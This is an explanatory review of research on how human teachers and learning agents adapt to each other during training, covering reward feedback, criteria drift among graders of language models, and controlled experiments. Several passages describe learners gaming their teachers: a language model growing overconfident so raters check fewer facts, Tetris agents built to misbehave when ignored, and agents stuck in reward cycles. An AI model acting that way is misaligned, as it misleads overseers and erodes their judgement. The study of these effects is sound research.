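# Co-adaptation between human teachers and learning agents during training

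## What co-adaptation in training is and how a teacher can change

Co-adaptation in training occurs when a human teacher changes how they teach as a learning agent improves, and those changes affect what the agent learns next. The agent, or learner, may be a robot, a simulated character or a language model.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of this pattern. One of the researchers trained a TurtleBot, a wheeled robot base with a camera, using a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. Every 33 milliseconds the robot drove forward, backed up, rotated in either direction, or did nothing. One task was to drive to a pink ball. The trainer praised good movements at first, then praised them less as the robot learned them, and kept feedback for behaviour that still needed work. Each of the five behaviours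 in the study took less than two minutes to train.

Suppose a trainer is teaching a robot to approach a ball. At first the robot mostly turns away. When it lurches towards the ball but stops short, the trainer gives it +4. A minute later it lurches nearly every time, and the same lurch earns nothing. Later still, it usually drives straight up to the ball, and a lurch earns −1. Animal trainers call this method shaping, and *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a mobile robot that learned several tasks this way. For a learning algorithm, though, the loss of reward is ambiguous. Lurching may never have been any good, the trainer may have come to expect more, or the trainer may be tired.

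### Policy, value and advantage

Researchers usually describe the learner's problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of states (the situations the learner can be in), actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward, a number attached to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. The learner's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing π.

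The action value Q<sup>π</sup>(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The state value V<sup>π</sup>(s) is the same expectation when the policy picks the first action as well, so V is the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the learner chooses each action. The advantage is the difference between them:

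A<sup>π</sup>(s, a) = Q<sup>π</sup>(s, a) − V<sup>π</sup>(s)

A positive advantage means an action leads to a better result than the learner would achieve on average from that state, and a negative one means it leads to a worse result.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose each of the lurching robot's attempts ends after one action, so Q is just the value of the outcome. Suppose also that the trainer privately values turning away at 0, lurching at 4 and driving straight at 10.

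| Stage of training | Turns away | Lurches | Drives straight | V | Advantage of lurching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.4 | +3.6 |
| Middle | 10% | 80% | 10% | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| Late | 0% | 10% | 90% | 9.4 | −5.4 |

As the learner improves, a trainer who signals the advantage will praise the lurch, then nearly ignore it, then scold it, even though their view of what a lurch is worth hasn't changed. MacGlashan and colleagues argue more generally that an action's advantage approaches 0 as the learner's probability of choosing it approaches 1, and that a middling action's advantage goes from positive to negative as the learner moves from the worst choice to the best. The advantage is a model of how people behave, and nobody supposes that trainers calculate it. They would need to see the learner's policy to calculate it exactly, so in practice they estimate it from what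 the learner does.

### The signals a teacher can send

Teachers can do more than reward and punish. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues distinguish four main kinds of teaching signal. In evaluative feedback, the teacher rates what the learner has just done. In demonstration, the teacher performs the task or steers the robot through it, and the learner learns from the recording. In correction, the teacher responds to a particular error by indicating what the learner should have done. In ranking, the teacher puts several attempts in order, which is often easier than scoring each one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) commonly uses rankings of this kind. People compare a language model's outputs, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Teachers can also create a curriculum by choosing the tasks and their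 order.

Teachers can adapt how they use each channel. A demonstrator can slow down or exaggerate, and a person who sets tasks can make them harder. People also move between channels. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two robots at early, middle and late points of learning and asked how they would help. Many answers were ratings, advice or demonstrations, but some people wanted to change the task, for instance by removing some of the vases that a cleaning robot had to avoid. Others said they would deliberately hold back, to let the robot work alone or to test what it had learned, so silence can also be a signal. Participants could only say what they would do, not intervene, and a teacher with a live robot may act differently.

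### Four ways a teacher can change

In the simplest case, the teacher follows one fixed rule, but their feedback changes because the rule takes the learner's behaviour as an input. This is policy-dependent feedback, and the trainer in the table is an example. Hilpert and colleagues found that some people judged a robot against its own past, remarking that its aim had "improved a lot", while others judged it against the task, complaining that it failed even to touch the box. Only a teacher who judges purely against the task can be stationary, meaning that they give the same signal for the same action in the same situation throughout.

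A teacher can also revise their mental model, meaning their belief about what the learner knows and how it learns. Suppose the robot in the illustration is still at the middle stage but happens to drive straight twice in a row. A trainer who concludes that it has reached the late stage will answer the next lurch with −5.4, although the robot's real policy calls for −0.2. The trainer is applying the same rule as before to a different belief. *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (Balzan, Santos and colleagues, 2025) simulates a teacher and students whose beliefs change while their decision rules stay fixed. The teacher learns which features of a concept each group of students can observe, and the students learn the concept and choose their questions.

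Better information can improve the teacher's belief. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had a learner indicate its estimate of the correct next action, through a virtual character in one study and a robot's gaze in another. They found that this feedback can improve both the teaching and the teacher's understanding of what the robot can do. Misleading cues can also change the teacher's belief. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews experiments in which scripted movement and gaze made robots look as if they were learning. People adjusted their demonstrations and exaggerated their actions even though the robots' internal models never updated.

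A teacher has a moving standard when their view of what is good changes. After watching a few dozen runs, for example, the trainer might decide that lurching is dangerous and should score 0 instead of 4. *Machine Teaching* (2017) describes how a teacher whose concept evolves during ordinary labelling work must go back and relabel earlier examples. Criteria drift is the special case in which grading outputs changes the grader's criteria. A teacher can also make new demands without changing their standard. Some of the teachers in the study by Hilpert and colleagues aimed at single subtasks early on and at the whole task towards the end, and a teacher who had planned that sequence from the start would have kept the same standard throughout.

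The learner's own optimisation can also influence the teacher. Training adjusts a learner towards whatever raises its signal, which sometimes includes changing the person who sends it. For example, a language model might answer so confidently that its raters check fewer facts. Confident answers then earn higher ratings, training makes them more common, and the raters check even less. This can happen without the model intending it. The influence may change the teacher's standard, their mental model or only their attention, so it overlaps with the changes above but has a different cause. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) lists preference drift caused by the loop itself as a source of uncertainty in such systems.

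These changes can be hard to tell apart by watching the trainer. The trainer in the table gives almost no feedback on lurching in the middle stage because the robot already lurches most of the time. A trainer who had come to think lurching worthless would give no feedback on it in the early stage either. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the tapering of feedback seen in earlier studies fits both policy-dependent teaching and fatigue. The difference matters for learning because the early praise remains good evidence that lurching is better than turning away if the trainer's rule is fixed, but is out of date if the trainer's standard has changed.

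### Why guarantees assume a stationary teacher

A learner can pool its experience because the reward function of a Markov decision process stays the same throughout training. If an action has earned 4 on average over a hundred tries, it will earn about 4 over the next hundred, and more tries improve the estimate. If a teacher's feedback is stationary and the teacher means the learner to maximise it, the feedback can stand in for the reward function, and standard algorithms apply. Similarly, *Machine Teaching* notes that supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, treats the target concept as fixed and defined by the labels. The feedback from the trainer in the table is not fixed in this way. Averaging one signal for lurching from each stage gives about −0.7, which does not describe the feedback at any stage.

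In the TurtleBot study, MacGlashan and colleagues showed on a physical robot that praise can have the opposite effect to the one the teacher intended. They used TAMER, an earlier algorithm that treats each piece of feedback as a sample of a fixed reward function. They trained the robot with many rapid rewards to stay still when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for staying, and it moved forward, because the single reward was weaker than the earlier burst and lowered the estimated value of staying below that of moving. They constructed the scenario to expose this fault, so it doesn't show how often the fault occurs. Their own algorithm, COACH, instead treats any positive signal as a reason to make the action more likely.

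Assuming that a teacher's feedback is stationary is convenient but not necessary. MacGlashan and colleagues and *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) both prove convergence for feedback equal to the advantage, which depends on the learner's current policy. Convergence means only that the learner's policy settles. It does not establish which policy the learner settles on or whether the teacher wanted that policy.

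The three can differ in the case of the lurching robot. Suppose it reaches a point where it lurches every time and has stopped trying anything else. V is then 4, the advantage of lurching is 0, and the trainer stays silent. Without feedback the robot has nothing to learn from, so training has settled on lurching, even though the trainer wanted the robot to drive straight. Training can also miss the trainer's goal when a learner treats a person's praise as a reward to accumulate. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier findings of "positive reward cycles", in which a learner can collect more reward by repeating a loop of praised actions than by finishing the task.

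Baraka and colleagues list convergence under stationary teaching and adaptation under non-stationary teaching as separate properties of a good system, but their definition of convergence already requires an acceptable policy. When teachers change, it is safer to assess acceptability separately from convergence, because if the teacher's standard has changed, someone has to decide whether to judge the policy by what the teacher wanted at the start of training or at the end.

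### Training, teamwork and one-way adaptation

Researchers also use "co-adaptation" for people and machines that work side by side. In *Becoming Team Members*, van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021) asked participants to work with a virtual robot to free an earthquake victim in a simulation. The robot could lift and break large rocks, while the person could lift only small ones but better understood how the rest would fall. Both adapted, but the person was not teaching the robot a behaviour chosen in advance. In training, the learner learns from the person's signals, examples or choice of tasks.

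The same paper separates three terms that others often use interchangeably. In its scheme, co-adaptation takes seconds to hours and may not last. Co-learning takes hours to weeks, has learning as an explicit goal and produces behaviour that persists. Co-evolution takes weeks to years and may never stabilise. Duration is a poor test for training, where a teacher may face a robot for two minutes or grade a model's outputs for months. The better test is whether each side's change depends on what the other does. Adaptation is one-way if only the learner adapts, as with a stationary teacher, or if only the teacher adapts, as with the scripted robots that Dallas and colleagues describe.

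How common two-way adaptation appears depends on how reviewers search for and select papers. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) classed 69 of 82 papers as two-way, 5 as one-way and 4 as both, while the other 4 did not state a direction. However, they had searched for mutual adaptation and included only papers that involved it. Moghaddam and Alipour, who reviewed human-AI collaboration more broadly, found mutual adaptation in only 7 of 50 works. Only the AI adapted in 8, only the human in 12, and neither in 23. Only 11 of the 50 followed the interaction beyond a single episode, which leaves little chance of seeing a person's standards change.

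## Observational studies of people training or grading a system over time

Most studies of people working with AI stop after one session, but one of the earliest experiments on training by reward ran for five months. In that experiment, reported in *Cobot* (2001), Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let users of LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people met and chatted in shared rooms, train a software agent called Cobot.

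### Fading feedback in an online community

Every few minutes Cobot picked one of nine actions, such as staying silent, raising a topic, introducing two users or starting a "roll call". In a roll call, a local word game, people announce that they agree with a phrase. Users could type commands to reward or punish Cobot, and a hug or a spank counted as mild praise or mild punishment. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and blended the policies of whoever was in the room. Between May and October 2000 it took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, about one for every 20 actions.

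In most reinforcement learning, a rising average reward indicates success, but Cobot's average reward fell. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that users' preferences changed. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and a feature that delighted them when it was new could later irritate them. The researchers base this mainly on their own experience as users and concede that it is hard to quantify. The second is that once Cobot behaved as a user wanted, that user saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake.

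The main evidence that trainers gave less feedback because they were satisfied comes from two of the most dedicated, whom the researchers call User M and User S. Both gave feedback less often as the months passed. User M gave 594 feedback events, almost a fifth of the total, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose roll calls with probability 0.99. User S gave 69, and the policy for S chose comments on the mood of the room with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice. Satisfaction is a plausible reason for M's decline in feedback. It is a weaker one for S, who had reason to continue because the policy still chose other actions most of the time.

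Of the 254 users, 218 gave 20 or fewer feedback events, and for the vast majority the learned policy stayed close to random. Few of the other users, then, can have stopped giving feedback because Cobot had learned what they liked. They may have had no strong preferences, as Isbell and colleagues suggest, or they may have given up on an agent that didn't seem to respond. The researchers had expected users to lose interest if their training had no clear effect, which is partly why they kept the learning problem small.

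*Cobot in LambdaMOO* by Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), a longer account of the project, also plots total feedback, praise and punishment combined, which fell too. If users had only come to dislike actions they once liked, punishment would have replaced praise and the total would not have fallen. Changing tastes therefore explain the decline only if bored users stopped responding altogether.

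The plotted curves are running averages over the whole experiment, which blurs the timing of changes in feedback. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users gave 0.18 units of feedback per action for the first 10,000 actions and 0.04 after that. The running average would be 0.11 after 20,000 actions and 0.06 after 60,000, so a single early drop would look like a long, steady decline. An average over all of Cobot's actions would also fall if a user visited the room less often.

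### Rising feedback in Sophie's Kitchen

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), expected to see the same decline, partly because of Cobot, but found the opposite. They had 18 people play Sophie's Kitchen, a video game in which a simulated robot had to learn to bake a cake. The robot used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of Q for each action in each state, adjusts it after each reward and favours the action with the highest estimate. The kitchen had around 10,000 states. Participants could influence the robot only by dragging the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1, which they could do at any moment while the robot carried on. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task the robot could do alone at the end. All but one succeeded. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some analyses cover only 13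 people.

Participants could also click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, but many people used them to suggest what the robot should do next. For eight people, fewer than half of the object rewards were about the object the robot had last used. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 participants praised an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which could not be a comment on anything useful the robot had done. Q-learning credits a reward to the action just taken, so if the robot had just turned towards the shelf, praise meant as "use the bowl" reinforced the turn.

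On average, 69.8% of rewards were positive. Most participants already gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly, which counted against Thomaz and colleagues' initial explanation that the robot was earning more praise as it improved. They suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that people stopped punishing it because it showed no reaction. Several participants said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from praise.

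This early praise sits awkwardly with the idea that teachers signal the advantage. Because V is itself an average of the Q values, the advantages, weighted by how often the learner takes each action, always average to zero:

Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a|s) A<sup>π</sup>(s, a) = V<sup>π</sup>(s) − V<sup>π</sup>(s) = 0

Early in the lurching robot's training, for instance, 90% of actions have an advantage of −0.4 and 10% have an advantage of 3.6, which average to zero. A teacher who signalled the advantage of every action would send nine slightly negative signals for each strongly positive one. The participants in Sophie's Kitchen sent mostly positive signals, even though the robot was still exploring almost at random. They didn't rate every action, and the 69.8% figure counts rewards regardless of size, so it doesn't refute the advantage model, but it does suggest that participants also used rewards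 to encourage the robot.

People gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session. By the third quarter, many participants were giving about one reward per action or more. Some of the extra rewards were wasted because the robot registered only the last one when several arrived in the same cycle. The increase also came late, when rewards help Q-learning less.

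Thomaz and colleagues attribute the rise in feedback to a change in participants' mental model of the robot. A Q-learning robot explores fairly randomly, and its progress often shows only when it starts again after a failure. Participants said that at some point they realised their feedback was helping, even though it had no immediate visible effect, and then gave more. Many said the robot learned in stages, with large, sudden improvements. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal because it comes from informal interviews after the game.

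By contrast, many people tried object rewards early but had stopped by the last quarter, and many said that these rewards didn't seem to be working. They were right, because the algorithm treated an object reward like any other.

### Why feedback rose in one study and fell in the other

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect how often people give feedback.

| | Cobot | Sophie's Kitchen |
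|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five months | One session |
| Teachers | 254 users of a chat community | 18 paid participants |
| Goal | None set; each user had their own tastes | Bake a cake, with pay tied to the result |
| Visible effect of training | Hard to see, as policies were blended | Sudden improvements after restarts |
| Feedback over time | Fell | Rose over the first three quarters |

Fatigue does not explain the results of either study well. Tired participants in Sophie's Kitchen would have given less feedback of every kind, but the same people gave more rewards overall and fewer object rewards within a single session. Training Cobot took little effort. Even User M gave only about four feedback events a day, and the average user gave about 12 in five months, so boredom is a more plausible explanation there than fatigue.

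Teachers' satisfaction can explain some of the decline in feedback to Cobot, and it is consistent with the rise in Sophie's Kitchen. For most of the session the robot could not yet bake a cake, so its teachers had little to be satisfied with. The reported trend ends after the third quarter, before the period when satisfied teachers would be most likely to stop giving feedback. Feedback could rise until a learner succeeds and then fall, in which case the two studies observed different parts of the same curve.

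A revised mental model explains the most findings. People who revise their model of the learner would use a signal more once they see that it works and drop it once they see that it doesn't, which matches both changes in Sophie's Kitchen. This may also explain why many Cobot users tried a few rewards and left. However, people may have used the signal more in Sophie's Kitchen simply because the robot did more things worth praising as it improved. Thomaz and colleagues checked whether this explained the high share of praise, but their check doesn't rule it out as the cause of the increase over time.

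Later work treats a decline in feedback as the usual pattern. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from several earlier studies that people give less feedback over time, and that less of it is positive. It also cites a finding that people give more positive feedback when they notice the learner improving. Both can be true if improvement is easier to see in some settings than in others. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues studied the frequency of feedback experimentally by varying the conditions under which people taught.

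### What people say they would do

In an interactive study, the learner limits what the teacher can usefully do. Hilpert and colleagues, who asked 34 people how they would help two robots shown on video, argue that this puts a "reactive mask" over the way people would choose to teach. When a robot misreads its teacher's signals, the teacher changes them to compensate, and the researchers then observe the changed signals. By this argument, the fact that players abandoned object rewards in Sophie's Kitchen is better evidence about the game's algorithm than about the players.

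The researchers studied teaching decisions by showing people clips of two robots in training instead of having them interact with the robots. One robot cleaned a room laid out as an eight-by-eight grid, and the other was an arm that pushed a box of medication across a table. People gave 204 responses to three clips per robot, taken from early, middle and late training. From these responses, the researchers identified four parts of a teaching decision and named their framework TOSS after them. The trigger is the behaviour that prompts the teacher to step in, the objective is what the teacher wants to change, the signal is what the teacher sends, and the strategy is the teacher's overall approach.

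People's objectives and strategies both changed between phases. They moved from subtasks towards the whole task, and they appeared to coach the robot until they thought more coaching would not improve it. They then changed its surroundings or its design, for example by adding a sensor. Hilpert and colleagues conclude that an interface that accepts only rewards will suit such teachers poorly. At that point, a user of Sophie's Kitchen could only have sent more rewards or stopped.

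Some people said they stayed silent to let the robot work alone or to test it, and others because they thought it had already mastered the task. One had run out of ideas: "I have reached the end of my wisdom". A log of rewards, such as Cobot's, would record nothing in any of these cases.

A single investigator did most of the coding, though colleagues and an outside workshop reviewed it. The same people answered the question for every phase, so some of the change may come from having answered it before. The mask argument is also weaker for a study of co-adaptation than for a study of natural teaching, because if teachers routinely compensate for a poor learner, the learner has to learn partly from that compensation.

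### People who grade language models

In all these studies the task stayed the same, and most of the evidence is about how people signalled. Research on grading language models looks more directly at whether the teacher's standard changes. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a model's outputs, and named what they saw "criteria drift". The user picks or writes criteria and marks sample outputs good or bad. The tool then generates several candidate checks for each criterion, some in code and some as instructions to another model, and keeps those that best match the user's marks.

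In sessions of little more than an hour, nine practitioners worked on a prompt for extracting the names of entities from 100 tweets. Grading the outputs changed their grading criteria. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them began by failing any output that contained an entity other than a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. The two participants who chose to grade some outputs before setting any criteria also kept refining their criteria.

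One participant twice marked an output as bad, without believing that it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks. A grader whose marks look consistent may therefore have changed their mind without recording it, and a learner trained on those marks would fit a standard that the grader no longer holds. Other participants went back and changed earlier grades, which keeps the record current but requires the tool to discard what it inferred from the old ones.

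The model in this study did not learn from the grades, so only the grader and the checks adapted. Even so, it is unclear whether the participants relaxed their rule on proper nouns because they realised it was too strict for the purpose or because the model could not meet it.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked whether drift of this kind is a form of overfitting to the outputs. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services. Each person read a prompt, wrote criteria for a good answer, then read three models' answers and revised or added to the criteria. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether the answer was easy to understand. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 4.2 each. The experts in both fields also began asking for layout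 features they had just seen in the answers, such as bulleted lists.

Some of the new criteria, however, corrected the models' outputs. One dietitian added a rule excluding two specific diets after a model's answer had recommended them. A count of changed criteria therefore cannot separate the experts' corrections from patterns they adopted from the answers. Szymanski and colleagues also asked everyone to refine or add criteria after reading the answers. No group took a second look at the prompt alone, which might have produced some of the same additions.

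### Ratings of the same idea weeks apart

Having people rate the same item twice is a more direct test of whether their standard has changed. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven research ideas in each of two waves, with a median gap of 23 days. Six of the ideas came from a language model. The seventh, a control, was a summary of a published paper close to the participant's field. It appeared in both waves, but participants were not told that it would. They scored each idea from 0 to 10 for overall quality and on eight narrower scales, such as originality and clarity, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

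The control idea's average score rose by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01, p = 0.121), so the study did not establish that the group had become more lenient. The rise varied from 0.31 to 0.48 points, and the p-value from 0.036 to 0.226, depending on how the researchers handled outliers. The relative weight people gave to the eight scales did not change significantly either.

The study shows that individuals were inconsistent. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if everyone had repeated their scores exactly, was 0.59 for overall quality. The researchers calculated that one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their view had changed. Calling this drift overstates the result, because a person who had a fixed standard but applied it inconsistently would produce the same pattern. If standards were moving steadily,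 longer gaps should also have led to larger changes, but the length of the gap made no significant difference.

Noise and drift in a teacher's ratings need different remedies. A learner can average out noise by using more ratings, including old ones. But if the teacher's standard is changing, old ratings bias the average towards a standard the teacher no longer holds.

Zhang and colleagues also ran one cycle of adaptation, in which they tuned an automatic evaluator to the first wave of ratings and used it to choose the model-written ideas for the second wave from the same pool of 100 per person. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old. After the researchers subtracted each person's change on the control idea, the difference was −0.16, and they conclude that the gain was transient. However, the interval around that figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes both zero and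 the original 0.29. Subtracting the change on a single control item per person also adds noise to the result. The safer conclusion is that the study could not distinguish better selection from more generous rating.

The control's rating may also have risen by contrast with weaker ideas. By the end of the second wave, participants had read a dozen model-written ideas, which they rated well below the control on average, and these may have lowered their sense of what was normal. The system's outputs would then have shifted the teacher's scale, an effect that Zhang and colleagues say their design cannot isolate. In a separate check, 24 other participants rated all seven ideas twice. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51, so this group showed no clear shift either.

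### Causes that observation cannot separate

We cannot tell from these records what makes a teacher change. User M's feedback could have fallen because Cobot had learned M's preference, because M had sat through a great many roll calls, or because five months had passed, and by October all three had happened. If the researchers had secretly reset Cobot to random behaviour, renewed rewards for roll calls would have favoured satisfaction as the explanation, while continued silence would have favoured boredom.

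The same problem affects the other studies. In Sophie's Kitchen, people's understanding of the robot grew while the robot improved, so either could explain a rise in praise. Separating the two would require two groups who watch equally good behaviour but differ in whether they believe their rewards produced it. For graders, one group could regrade old outputs after reading new ones, and another could regrade them after the same delay without reading anything new. A difference between those groups would come from the new outputs, not the passage of time. Such controls matter even more when a model is trained on approval, because training can select the outputs that shift the grader's judgement. MacGlashan and colleagues made a similar comparison with a virtual dog, keeping its final behaviour the same for everyone and varying only what it had done before.

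## Controlled experiments on reward and punishment

MacGlashan and colleagues designed their experiment with the virtual dog so that a stationary teacher would respond identically in every condition. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for pay, and asked them to train the dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on any green squares.

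### The same step after different histories

The researchers told participants that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them an example of each. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares. An alright dog went left, then up, then on to the goal, which avoided the green squares but took longer than necessary. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided the green squares. After every step, participants set a slider from −50 to 50, with labels for shocks, scolding, praise and treats, and "Do Nothing" at zero.

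Each person trained the dog for three episodes, all from the same starting square. The dog followed a script and ignored the feedback. In the first two episodes, its performance was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared how participants rated the first step of the third episode, when they all saw the same action in the same situation.

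| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating | Median rating | Sign of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

Each group's ratings differed significantly from zero. In pairwise comparisons, the "bad" group differed from each of the others, but the "alright" and "good" groups did not differ from each other. People tended to praise a mediocre step if the dog had been doing worse and to punish it otherwise. A stationary rule cannot explain this pattern.

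The results fit the general idea of policy-dependent feedback better than they fit the advantage model. If a dog always takes the alright route, its first step is what its policy would do, so the advantage is zero, but trainers still punished the step. They had already rated that route twice and may have expected the dog to have dropped it by then. They may also have combined a fixed dislike of detours with some credit for improvement. Individual trainers also varied. The mean in the "bad" group is so far below the median that some trainers in it must have punished the step. Because trainers knew which label their dog had, the experiment can't separate the effect of the label from that of the behaviour.

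### Three training strategies

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that policy-dependent feedback lets trainers use three strategies, and relate these to established reinforcement methods in behaviour analysis. The lurching robot from the first section, with the same invented numbers, can illustrate all three.

With diminishing returns, the trainer gradually reduces praise for a good action as the learner adopts it. The advantage of driving straight falls from 9.6 at the early stage to 5.8 at the middle stage and 0.6 at the late stage. The fading feedback saves the trainer effort and removes the need to declare that training is over.

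With differential feedback, the size of the signal depends on how much the behaviour has improved or worsened. Early in training, driving straight earns 9.6 and a lurch earns 3.6, so the robot can learn which is the bigger improvement.

Policy shaping means praising an imperfect action while it is an improvement and punishing it later, as the trainer did with the lurch. This guides the learner even when its behaviour is still far from correct.

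The dog experiment directly tests only policy shaping. MacGlashan and colleagues built their COACH algorithm to learn from trainers who use any of the three feedback strategies.

### Believing that one is teaching

Knox and colleagues studied people training agents that actually learned. Students at the University of Texas at Austin trained agents to play Tetris, in which the player packs falling pieces into complete rows, which then disappear. The agents used TAMER, the algorithm from the TurtleBot study. The agent chose where to put each piece, and the student could press one key to reward the last placement or another to punish it. To measure learning, the researchers froze each agent at regular intervals and counted the rows it cleared per game over 20 games.

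In their first experiment, 27 students knew that they were teaching the agent, while 30 others believed they were critiquing a recording. Over 720 placements, the researchers detected no difference in how often the two groups gave feedback or in how well their agents played. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses account for the data, favoured "no difference" by 4.28 to 1 for performance and 4.67 to 1 for frequency. The results supported neither of the researchers' predictions. Their main guess was that the teachers would cut their feedback sharply once the agent played reasonably well, but some of them thought teachers would be more attentive and give more.

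This result is evidence against the idea that people give less feedback because they think their job as a teacher is done. However, the researchers told both groups to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, which encourages people to judge every placement whether or not they are teaching. Both groups gave feedback very often. For the next experiment, the researchers told students to reward or punish only when they felt it was necessary.

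### An agent that misbehaves when ignored

The second experiment tested whether an agent could get more feedback by playing badly when its trainer's attention lapsed. A "greedy" agent, trained by 19 students, always chose the placement it predicted would earn the most feedback. A "reactive" agent, trained by 30, chose worse placements when its trainer's recent feedback became less frequent. The measure of frequency gave most weight to the last few pieces, so it would fall from 1 to 0.2 if a trainer who had responded to every piece skipped one.

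Trainers might give more feedback when an agent plays badly simply because there is more to punish. To control for this, Knox and colleagues paired 30 more students with trainers from the reactive group. Each of these students trained an agent whose misbehaviour depended on the partner's feedback instead of their own.

Feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the three groups, but the greedy agents learned to play significantly better than the reactive (p = 0.015) and paired (p = 0.024) agents.

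Knox and colleagues nevertheless conclude from a subset of the trainers that the reactive agents increased feedback. They reasoned that deliberate bad play only looks bad if the agent can otherwise play well, so they kept only trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than 10 rows, and removed the partners of those who failed. This left 10 trainers with reactive agents, 16 with greedy agents and 10 with paired agents. In this subset, trainers of reactive agents gave feedback more often than trainers of greedy ones, but the difference was marginal (p < 0.1).

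Selecting trainers by their results could by itself produce such a difference. If misbehaving agents are harder to train, the people who succeed with them may be those who would have given a lot of feedback anyway. The full sample is more reliable because it keeps the benefit of random assignment.

The researchers offer two explanations for why the misbehaving agents learned less well. Feedback on bad placements may have taught the agents to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, when they needed to tell the best moves from good ones. Or frustrated trainers may have given worse feedback. The researchers suggest testing this by relabelling the same placements with one fixed feedback rule, which would show whether the choice of placements alone made the agents learn less well.

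### Reward as an incentive or a message

Both experiments treat feedback as a judgement of what the learner did, but a trainer might instead use it as an incentive. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people intend reward as an incentive or as a message. A trainer who intends it as an incentive should expect the learner to collect as much of it as possible, while one who intends it as a message should expect the learner to work out which actions are correct.

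The two uses come apart when a learner can return to where it started and earn the same reward again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a path to a house has two tiles, A and B. Fido the dog starts on A. His owner gives him a biscuit, worth 1, for every step towards the house, including the last step through the door, and does nothing when he steps back. If Fido walks straight home he gets two biscuits and the session ends. If he walks from A to B and back again, he gets a biscuit every second step for as long as he keeps going. With a discount factor of γ, the two plans are worth:

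Going home: 1 + γ

Pacing: 1 + γ<sup>2</sup> + γ<sup>4</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − γ<sup>2</sup>)

At γ = 0.9, going home is worth 1.9 and pacing about 5.3, so a reward-maximising Fido gets stuck in a positive reward cycle and never goes inside. This happens only if he values future reward enough, because going home is worth more when γ is below about 0.62. The owner can also break the cycle by punishing each backward step as strongly as she rewards each forward one, which cuts the value of pacing to about 0.53. If Fido instead interpreted the biscuits as a sign that stepping towards the house is correct, he would walk home.

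Ho and colleagues used a three-by-three grid with a path along two sides, a garden to avoid and a house in the far corner. In their first experiment, 39 people each rated single steps by 24 dogs, covering every possible move. Feedback from 36 of them contained at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of steps that earns more reward than punishment. The researchers counted cycles that included punishment only if the participant had also judged that a dog would accept punishment in exchange for reward. One six-step loop went most of the way along the path and back through the garden, and it earned a dog 1.20 on average, when a single reward could be at most 1.

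The participants fell mainly into two groups. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could earn a reward on every step by walking back and forth along it. Most of this second group understood that the dog was supposed to reach the house. They may have been teaching it to stay on the path first.

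Praise and scolding may naturally be messages, while biscuits and shocks may naturally be incentives, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half could use only physical rewards and punishments, and half could use only praise and scolding. Positive reward cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of 40 people in the first group and 35 of 40 in the second.

### What trainers notice about a learner

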